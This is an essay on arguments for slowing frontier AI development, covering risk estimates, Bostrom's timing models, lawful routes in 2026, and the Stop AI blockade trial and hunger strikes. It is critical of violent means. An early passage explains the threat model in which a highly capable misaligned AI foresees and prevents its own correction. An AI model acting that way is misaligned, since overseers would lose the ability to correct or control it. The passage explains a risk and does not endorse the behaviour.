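# Slowing AI development and the use of extreme means: arguments, cases and limits

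## The case for slowing AI and the step to extreme means

Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence aim to delay the most capable AI systems until people understand their dangers better. These systems, and the companies that build them, are usually called frontier AI. Supporters of delay include researchers, legislators, consumer groups and some employees of the companies, and most of them work through persuasion, lawsuits and legislation. But a few people have gone further. Activists have blockaded an AI company's office, someone firebombed an executive's home, and some strategists have written about enforcing a ban with airstrikes or sabotaging a rival country's AI projects. All of these count as extreme means, which are ways of forcing a delay that break the law, harm people or property, or use military or other overwhelming power. Anyone who defends them has to start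 from the case for delay, which is serious but depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

### Why superintelligence might be dangerous

The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers build a modern AI system by starting with a huge network of random numerical connections and adjusting it, an enormous number of times, in whatever direction improves its results, rather than by writing out its behavior line by line. The resulting system often works very well, but its makers cannot read its aims directly from the network. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) guesses that many people would worry more if they knew this, since they assume that somebody programmed these systems in the ordinary way.

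That leaves the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance, because people notice the bad behavior and retrain the system. A system much more capable than its makers might foresee the correction and prevent it, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that researchers have little understanding of how such systems work and no robust way to control them. They think building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and probably to human extinction. They also worry about misuse (biological weapons, for instance), war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. Writers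 on the subject call dangers of this size existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four in 2025. These estimates are judgments with no experimental basis. The case for delay, though, depends less on the level of risk than on how fast waiting would reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks no amount of research will change it has a reason to want a permanent ban but little reason to want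 a one-year delay. Someone who puts it at 5% and expects research to halve it every year has quite a good reason to wait.

### Slowing, pausing and halting

Grace counts several things as slowing down: a general fall in the speed of progress, as when funding dries up; a shift of effort from risky kinds of AI to other kinds; and a stop to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. A pause, in the stricter sense, stops frontier development for a limited time, while a halt stops it until the work meets stated safety conditions. A six-month pause ends after six months whatever researchers have learned by then, but a halt could last much longer. Barnett and Scher, who favor a worldwide halt, think the necessary understanding could take decades.

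Grace thinks even a short delay might be worth a lot. Safety research and policy work would continue during an extra year, and since the whole world gets that year, only a tiny part of eight billion person-years has to go into something useful for the delay to matter. Governments change, and public opinion can move very quickly (her example is February 2020), so a campaign that wins one year of delay may find it easier to win the next.

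### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose a year's delay cuts the chance of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.5%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million expected lives. This figure is a probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes, in each of which the delay saves either everybody or nobody.

But during a year's delay, people also die whom advanced AI might have saved, for example by curing their diseases. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI arriving a year earlier would have prevented a third of them, the delay would lose about 21 million lives, 19 million fewer than it would be expected to save. If the delay cut the risk by only 0.1 points, it would save 8 million expected lives and still lose 21 million, a net loss of 13 million.

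In general the delay pays when

*population × cut in risk > yearly deaths × share of those deaths that earlier AI would prevent.*

With a cut of 0.5 points, the two sides balance if AI would prevent about 64% of deaths in its first year, and with a cut of 0.1 points they balance at about 13%. Waiting is better in both cases if the share is below 13%, and worse in both if it is above 64%, so the choice of cut changes the answer only for someone who thinks the share lies between those figures. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. A factor of five in the cut is enough to turn a strong argument for delay into an argument against it, and honest estimates could easily differ by that much.

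The sum also leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, includes them and concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity will one day settle the stars, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives, on a conservative estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about a hundredth of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it.

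By the same proportion, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth more than a million years of delay, and a single year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The reversal in the worked example no longer occurs. Nearly every other harm also becomes negligible by comparison. This feature of the argument matters most for extreme means, because those harms could include a burned building or a dead guard.

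Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. He argues that because these people will all die anyway, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. The 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately then lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

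That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterward. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or immediately, if the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less. Take an initial risk of 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives an immediate launch, because waiting achieves too little. At 10% a year the best delay is about eight months, at 50% about two and a half years, and at 90% about fifteen months, since by then the work is soon done. Longer waits need a high initial risk combined with fairly slow progress. Bostrom's fuller models add discounting of the future, the quality of life and safety tests, and most of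 them still give delays of months or a few years.

One assumption biases the simple formula toward haste. Bostrom sets a constant death rate of one person in forty each year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. In a world of 8 billion, this means 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by the paper's own daily figure. Real deaths come later than the formula assumes because much of the world's population is young. Using the observed death rate instead lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. That overcorrects, since any group's death rate rises as its members age, but it shows that the formula's exact output deserves little weight.

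In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom's own position is more hedged than the 97% figure suggests. The forum version of the paper opens with a note that the analysis leaves out the risk-minimizing point of view and that other important factors would affect the best date all things considered. His practical summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until superintelligence is nearly possible and then pause, because researchers learn most about safety when they have the actual system to study.

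The right delay also depends on whose interests count, so no calculation can give a neutral answer. In an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. The old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy.

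### Objections to delay

The most common objection to slowing AI is that less careful developers will catch up. If the most cautious company or country stops, others will keep going, and those who care least about safety will build superintelligence first. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with work moving underground or into military programs.

Grace replies that people who say this have usually assumed they are in an arms race without checking. She sets out a small game in which two players each choose to build or pass. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. If both pass, each always gets 0. The expected results for one player are as follows.

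| Chance that building destroys everything | Build alone | Build while rival builds | Pass while rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

With these payoffs, each side does better to build whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and better to stop whatever the other does if it is above 90%. In between, each side wants to stop if it can trust the other to stop, so talking to the rival is worth more than outrunning it. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. They don't refute the objection for someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the prize is large, because for that person the game is close to an arms race. But the same essay has a more detailed model in which misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the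 rival puts all its effort into speed. The best strategy there is still to put all effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. Grace (2023) adds in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

Some history also supports her view. Countries with very different politics have refrained from cloning humans, though no treaty requires them to. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on early work with recombinant DNA and then to lasting rules. Restraint is harder with AI than in these cases because AI is profitable at every step. The companies take the objection seriously. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work when it believes it has no significant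 lead over a competitor.

Another objection is that AI capabilities could jump when a pause ends. If a law stops the training of new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused computing power accumulates, and developers can advance a long way as soon as the law expires. Bostrom thinks such a jump would be riskier than steady progress, since nobody would have had practice with the systems in between. In the worst case, ordinary consumer hardware becomes good enough to run dangerous models, and then no one can govern them. Restricting chips and algorithms too would address the buildup. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to monitor computing power before any halt begins, and Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research into better algorithms. But such restrictions need a much stronger control apparatus, which is why Bostrom lists a drift toward totalitarian government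 among the dangers. Grace finds it plausible that faster progress now means smoother progress later, but also plausible that it does not, and knows of no decisive analysis.

Slowing AI would also mean losing some of its benefits, which the worked example quantifies. Grace suggests that the choice is less stark than it looks, because narrower AI systems could keep helping medicine while work on the most general ones stops. She also doubts that a halt would last forever. Bostrom takes that possibility seriously, because a tightly enforced world ban would leave nowhere for development to resume, and each new set of officials may find its own reasons to postpone the restart. Barnett and Scher concede that their preferred path delays benefits, is difficult to carry out and is not a complete strategy.

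These objections show that the value of delay depends heavily on when it comes, how widely it applies and how it comes about, but not that delay is a mistake. For example, a year of delay is more useful if the leading developers agree to use it for testing than if they move their work where outsiders can't see it.

### Lawful routes in late 2026

Grace complains that people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture terrorism or an impossibly perfect global agreement, and so stop thinking about it. Her own list is full of mundane measures, such as persuading researchers to change fields, moving investments, agreeing on precautions in advance, and regulating the chip trade. By the end of 2026, people in the United States had several lawful ways to pursue a slowdown, some of them quite sweeping.

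Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Under the definition in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the banned systems include AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, had endorsed the bill, and that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Critics objected that China would carry on, and Sanders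 answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The bill has not become law. Democrats have since won back Congress, which improves its prospects somewhat, though President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

Others have gone to court. On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that they also want to bar AI systems from conducting research into more capable systems on their own. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. It alleges that the companies endanger public health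 and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that the nonprofits have had to divert money from other work to deal with the harm. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on November 13. A judge has the authority to issue an order, and the companies can answer and appeal, though a consumer statute is an odd basis for stopping an industry.

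A company can also slow its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Bostrom finds this kind of pause, in which a developer uses part of its lead to take precautions, relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Ending at that point also limits what such a pause can achieve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's pause will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

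Public opinion leans toward caution. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, and they sided against the data centers in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire). Opponents of data centers talk mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so these votes shouldn't be read as a judgment on the risk of extinction. Still, a campaign to delay AI has a large, sympathetic public, whose support it could lose.

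### The inference to extreme means

None of these routes has stopped frontier development, and a person who expects superintelligence within a few years may feel that courts and legislatures will be too late. At that point a short argument becomes tempting:

1. The stakes are vast.
2. Delay lowers the risk.
3. This act brings delay.
4. So this act is right.

Someone can accept the first three lines of the argument and still reject the last. "Delay lowers the risk", if true, applies to delay that lets safety research continue and leaves developers willing to cooperate. Delay caused by fear or force may instead make laboratories secretive and lead them to treat safety researchers as enemies. The third line mentions only one effect of the act. The size of the stakes, which seems to give the argument most of its force, multiplies the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

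Suppose that an attack on a company has a 1% chance of bringing about the year's delay in the worked example. If that delay would save 40 million expected lives, the attack would save 400,000, and a person who considers only this benefit may think it monstrous not to act. But suppose the attack also has a 5% chance of discrediting a law that would have brought the same delay. That is an expected loss of 2 million lives, so the attack does more harm than good by 1.6 million lives, even before counting its victims. Replacing 40 million with Bostrom's astronomical numbers increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so the attack still does more harm than good. These percentages are invented, but anyone who recommends the attack is also relying on invented percentages.

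Each of the cases that follow therefore faces four questions.

Whether extreme means would slow AI development depends largely on replaceability, the claim that if one person or company stops, others will soon do the same work. Where that is true, even an act that fully succeeds against its target delays development very little.

Bostrom lists violence by supporters of a pause among the ways the effort could backfire, because attitudes would then harden and institutions would lose the ability to pass careful safety policy. Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's extreme wing can increase or reduce support for its moderates. Violence can also lead to securitization, in which governments treat AI policy as a security issue and move decisions from open debate to police and defense agencies.

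*Who has the authority to decide?* A legislature that bans superintelligence acts for the people who will live with the drawbacks of waiting, and they can vote it out, whereas a lone attacker is accountable to nobody. A harmful act is also more likely to happen when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it alone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups consider a harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking meant to change a law or policy, usually with acceptance of punishment. It at least submits the decision to public judgment afterward, and some defendants then ask a court to excuse them on grounds of necessity. States claim an authority that individuals lack, and the draft treaty that would allow military strikes depends on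 that claim.

On a consequentialist view, acts are right or wrong only because of their results, so no act is ruled out in itself. Many people instead believe in side constraints, which are moral limits, such as not killing the innocent, that good results do not by themselves override. For them, an attack on an engineer can be wrong even if every estimate in its favor is correct. Consequentialists may also end up with firm rules, because the predictions used to justify an act can be mistaken. Grace distinguishes actions that are good on almost any view of the world from plans that are good only if one elaborate theory is right and terrible if it is wrong. Killing someone because of a forecast is a plan of the second kind, and the person making the forecast is usually in a poor position to check it.

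## A blockade at OpenAI and the defense of necessity

On February 22, 2025, members of a small group called Stop AI chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. One of them, a retired college teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, spent about a week in jail for it in August 2026. She seems to have been the first person jailed for protesting AI development. The blockade was about as mild as extreme means get, since it broke the law but injured nobody and did OpenAI little harm. It led to a trial in which the defense hoped to argue that the danger of AI can excuse a crime.

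### The blockade and the trial

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on building AI that could displace or destroy humanity. Its core was a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Two of them, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner (who left the group in November 2025), faced charges for blocking OpenAI's entrances and the road outside three times in September and October 2024. Before the February blockade, Stop AI announced in a notice for the trial, then expected in January 2025, that the two would plead necessity, a legal defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and immediate harm.

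A reporter for KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* watched that blockade, which took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," Reichstadter said before he locked the chain. Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite onlookers to join an act of civil disobedience. OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Kaufmyn and the others refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

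Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She and her two co-defendants never denied blocking the doors. They wanted a trial because a jury would then have to hear about the risk of extinction.

They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about that risk. An investigator from the Public Defender's Office tried several times to reach him at the company's headquarters and through its online portal. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reports that the investigator served him at a San Francisco theater in November 2025. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and it did so in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI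 HQ*, though Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial opened in June 2026.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day inside counts double. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She began serving her sentence on August 14.

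### What the jury heard

In California, a judge can keep a necessity defense from the jury if the evidence the defendant describes beforehand could not establish every element. Begert had not yet ruled on this when the trial opened. Kaufmyn expected about ten days in court if Begert allowed the defense and fewer if he didn't.

How he ruled is unclear. Neither the district attorney nor Gazetteer SF, which covered the opening of the trial and the sentence, reported whether he instructed the jury on necessity. Two things suggest that the jurors heard at least part of the argument. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn was surprised that his testimony did not persuade the jury. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("First in the world"), also described the jury as unconvinced that her fears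 justified breaking the law. But the judge might have admitted Russell's testimony for a different purpose, because of a California appeals court ruling from a few weeks earlier.

The ruling was *People v. Hsiung*, decided on April 30, 2026. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the lawyer John Simpson, summarizes it. The defendant had co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group whose members enter farms without permission to film and remove animals. A Sonoma County jury convicted him in 2023 over incursions at a chicken farm and a duck farm. The appeals court held that, as a matter of law, he could not use the necessity defense. It nevertheless reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Those crimes require specific intent, which someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that necessity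 makes a trespass lawful may lack. The defendant had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was legal, and the court thought he should have been allowed to argue to the jury that he held such a belief. It upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property, because a mistake about the law is no defense to that charge.

Kaufmyn was also charged with trespass with intent to interfere with a business, so Begert may have excluded necessity but let Russell testify as evidence that Kaufmyn's belief was sincere. Whatever instructions the jurors had, they convicted her, and an acquittal would not have bound any other court.

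### The elements of necessity

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, puts the burden of proof on defendants. They must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. they acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
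4. they actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would also have believed this;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard meets all six requirements. Kaufmyn did not create the danger from AI, and her sincerity is hard to doubt. An AI protester has difficulty meeting the other four.

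Kaufmyn's defense is strongest on the comparison of dangers. A chained door at a closed office is a small harm, although it can be a serious one if somebody inside needs to get out, and District Attorney Brooke Jenkins accused the protesters of endangering public safety. Human extinction is about as large a harm as there could be. In the earlier worked example, a year's delay worldwide saved 40 million expected lives, so a day's delay would save about 110,000. If necessity depended only on the balance of harms, then on those numbers it would excuse almost any trespass and many worse crimes, so its limits have to come from the other requirements.

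The requirement of reasonable belief has two parts. The first is whether a reasonable person could think the danger is real. Kaufmyn could point to Altman, who has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI recalls in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Judges may still be wary. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, a federal judge restricted Russell's testimony to "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, though extinction had much less to do with that case than with Kaufmyn's.

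The other part is whether a reasonable person could think the *act* necessary to prevent the harm. The office was empty when its doors were chained, and no one has identified any work that this stopped. Even a week-long blockade on working days would have inconvenienced one company while its competitors carried on. Someone could share all of Kaufmyn's fears and still not believe that sitting in front of this door would prevent the harm.

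The emergency requirement is even harder to meet. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that she saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". That is a long time by the standards of a legal emergency. The activists answer that the time to act is the last moment when disaster can be avoided, which may come well before the disaster itself. Reichstadter compares the situation to being pushed toward a cliff whose edge nobody can see. The argument has some force, since a passenger who pulls the emergency brake a mile before a broken bridge has not acted too early. But if nobody knows where the edge is, the same argument would justify a blockade on any day, and it's then hard to say what makes a particular day an emergency.

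Judges have mostly looked at planning. In *Hsiung* the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian to assess footage, and trained teams, and both incursions took place during or just before an animal-rights conference. The court thought this undermined any claim that the defendant had acted in an emergency. In a transcript published as the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025), a trial judge in an animal-rescue case similarly found "some inherent conflict" between an immediate danger and organizing an event to combat it. Stop AI had blocked OpenAI before and had publicized its necessity plea in advance. The law makes its exception for people who have no time to ask anyone else, though this seems a little unfair morally, since sensible people plan their response to a slow danger.

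The lack of a legal alternative is probably the hardest element to prove. The *Hsiung* court noted that California law gives private citizens a way to seek official action against animal cruelty, and that there was no evidence the defendant had tried it. Kaufmyn could have moved to the sidewalk, and she could have lobbied, campaigned and voted. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who occupied a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court held that petitioning Congress always counts as a legal alternative in such cases, however unlikely it is to succeed.

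An activist can object that a lawful route is not "adequate" if it won't work in time. California's governor had vetoed the state's main AI safety bill five months before the blockade, and lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue over the risk. Yet by late 2026 nonprofits had sued the leading companies and members of Congress had proposed a ban, which suggests that the lawful routes were slow but still open. A judge who treats a legislature as inadequate because it decided wrongly also takes that decision away from the voters. This is the same problem of authority as before, and it arises even when a protester uses only a padlock.

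### Climate protesters in court

Some American courts have been more generous. Legal Newsline's *Focus switches to climate activist pastor allowed to present 'necessity defense'* describes two cases from 2018. In Minnesota, a judge threw out the charges against pipeline protesters before they could argue necessity. In Spokane, Washington, a trial court agreed to let George Taylor, a 78-year-old retired minister, argue it after he allegedly blocked a coal train. Prosecutors appealed, and the Washington Supreme Court sided with Taylor in 2021. Under that state's rule, a defendant can try to show that a history of futile attempts has made the legal routes illusory. An AI protester would find this rule much easier to meet than the *Schoon* rule, but could still easily be convicted after being allowed to argue necessity.

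English courts can be stricter. In October 2023 two young supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate campaign, sprayed water-based orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library in Oxford. Three weeks earlier the government had approved a large new North Sea oil field. By the campaign's own account (Just Stop Oil, 2026), Judge Gledhill ruled before the trial that the defendants could not argue that a conviction would be disproportionate or that they believed they had consent. He also suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. In September 2026 he gave them suspended sentences. As with Kaufmyn, the protesters' reasons did not excuse the crime, but the punishment was fairly light.

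### Civil disobedience in Rawls and King

An act can be a crime and still be right. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known philosophical account of when this is true of civil disobedience. Rawls assumes a mostly just society in which protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice. They act openly and accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. In his view, such acts are justified if the injustice is substantial and clear, ordinary political appeals have failed, and respect for the law would survive everyone with an equally good complaint doing the same.

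Martin Luther King Jr. wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" in April 1963, after his arrest for marching in defiance of a court order, to answer white clergymen who thought the demonstrations unwise and badly timed. He listed four steps in a nonviolent campaign: finding out whether injustice exists, negotiating, "self-purification" (preparing to accept blows and jail without retaliating), and only then direct action. Birmingham's merchants had promised to take down their segregation signs and then mostly left them up. King wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". He was less patient than Rawls. He thought that "wait" had almost always meant "never", and he wanted direct action to create enough tension to force a community that had refused to negotiate to do so.

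The OpenAI blockade was open and nonviolent. The protesters announced what they were doing through a bullhorn in front of the press, and nobody hit or threatened anyone. Rawls worried that interfering with other people's liberties makes the appeal to their conscience less clear, and a locked door does interfere. But sit-ins at lunch counters also obstructed businesses, and few people now think this made them illegitimate.

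Kaufmyn accepted punishment. She told Gazetteer SF before the trial, "I'm willing to accept the consequences," and she then went to jail. She also sought an acquittal by pleading necessity, which meant claiming she had committed no crime. This was consistent with accepting punishment, which does not require giving up the right to contest it. King, for example, fought his Birmingham conviction up to the Supreme Court, lost in 1967, and served his sentence. Reichstadter's conduct is harder to fit to the theory, because police arrested him again at OpenAI in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away.

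The blockade looks weaker as a last resort. Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members were blocking the road outside OpenAI by that September. Other people had spent years writing open letters and lobbying without success, and the group could reasonably rely on that. But the group itself had done little of what King meant by negotiation, and its demand that OpenAI cease its main business left little to negotiate.

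The requirement of a clear injustice raises the most serious difficulty. Rawls wanted to reserve civil disobedience mainly for violations of equal basic liberties, because the public can recognize these, and he left disputes over economic policy to ordinary politics. Anyone in Birmingham could read the segregation signs, whereas the danger from AI is a forecast on which informed people differ enormously, and it threatens OpenAI's engineers along with everyone else. Activists reply that the injustice is already happening, because a few companies are imposing a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter told the reporter, Wilkins, that the companies have no right to endanger his family. If the risk is anywhere near what the companies' own leaders have said, this is a serious complaint of injustice even if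 the disaster never occurs. But the size of the risk matters, since cars and power stations also impose small risks of death on people who never agreed to them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a similar problem in "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", an essay on demonstrations against American missiles in Europe. He distinguished protesters who think a policy unjust from those who think it dangerous or foolish. He also distinguished attempts to make the majority think again from attempts to make a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up. He found pressure of the second kind hardest to justify when protesters merely think the policy unwise, because they are substituting their judgment for everybody else's on a question that voters are entitled to decide.

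Stop AI's members described the blockade both as a way to stop OpenAI and as a way to send a message. Kirchner said that they would put their bodies on the line to prevent OpenAI from building its system, which sounds like coercion. In practice, a blockade with a chain on a Saturday was largely symbolic. Rawls's theory of civil disobedience allows for this kind of planned, public protest, but the same features weaken a necessity defense, because a court wants to see someone with no time to plan doing something that might really stop the harm.

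### Hunger strikes and a lobby occupation

A hunger strike avoids most of these problems because the protester bears the harm. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter fasted for two weeks in 2022 outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor to draw attention to climate change, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI, and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter gave up after 30 days, saying that his body was beginning to shut down.

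Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a parallel fast outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while Sheremet planned to continue. The magazine Dazed reported that several researchers from DeepMind and Meta's nearby offices came over to talk to the strikers, but many more walked past looking at the floor.

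A fast outside an office breaks no law, so it needs no legal defense, and if the striker has misjudged the risk from AI, it is mainly the striker who suffers. This greatly reduces the worry about individuals who act alone on a mistaken forecast. Hunger strikes still apply a troubling kind of pressure, since the target must give way or watch somebody starve. A company that changed its plans for one striker would also have trouble refusing the next, who might want the opposite. Other people can suffer too. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, which he said he did to guarantee them a future.

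On August 10, 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They held it for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI, organized the occupation and described it as one of many protests across more than 20 states that month. An organizer, Raya Gupta, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections bought by technology companies, and the students' signs accused OpenAI of buying senators.

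These complaints differ from Stop AI's. A student who objects to OpenAI's political spending may have no interest in delaying superintelligence, and might be satisfied by a campaign finance law. But the student protest fits Rawls's account more easily than the blockade does, because it concerns who holds political power and its target was an office that exists to influence legislators.

### What the protests achieved

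There is no sign that any of these actions delayed an AI system, and the activists mostly claim other effects. Reichstadter said that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman received a subpoena. At Kaufmyn's press conference before the trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the safety nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take nonviolent direct action. Kaufmyn's supporters have called her the Rosa Parks of AI risk, according to *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026), a Human Rights Research Center statement condemning her imprisonment.

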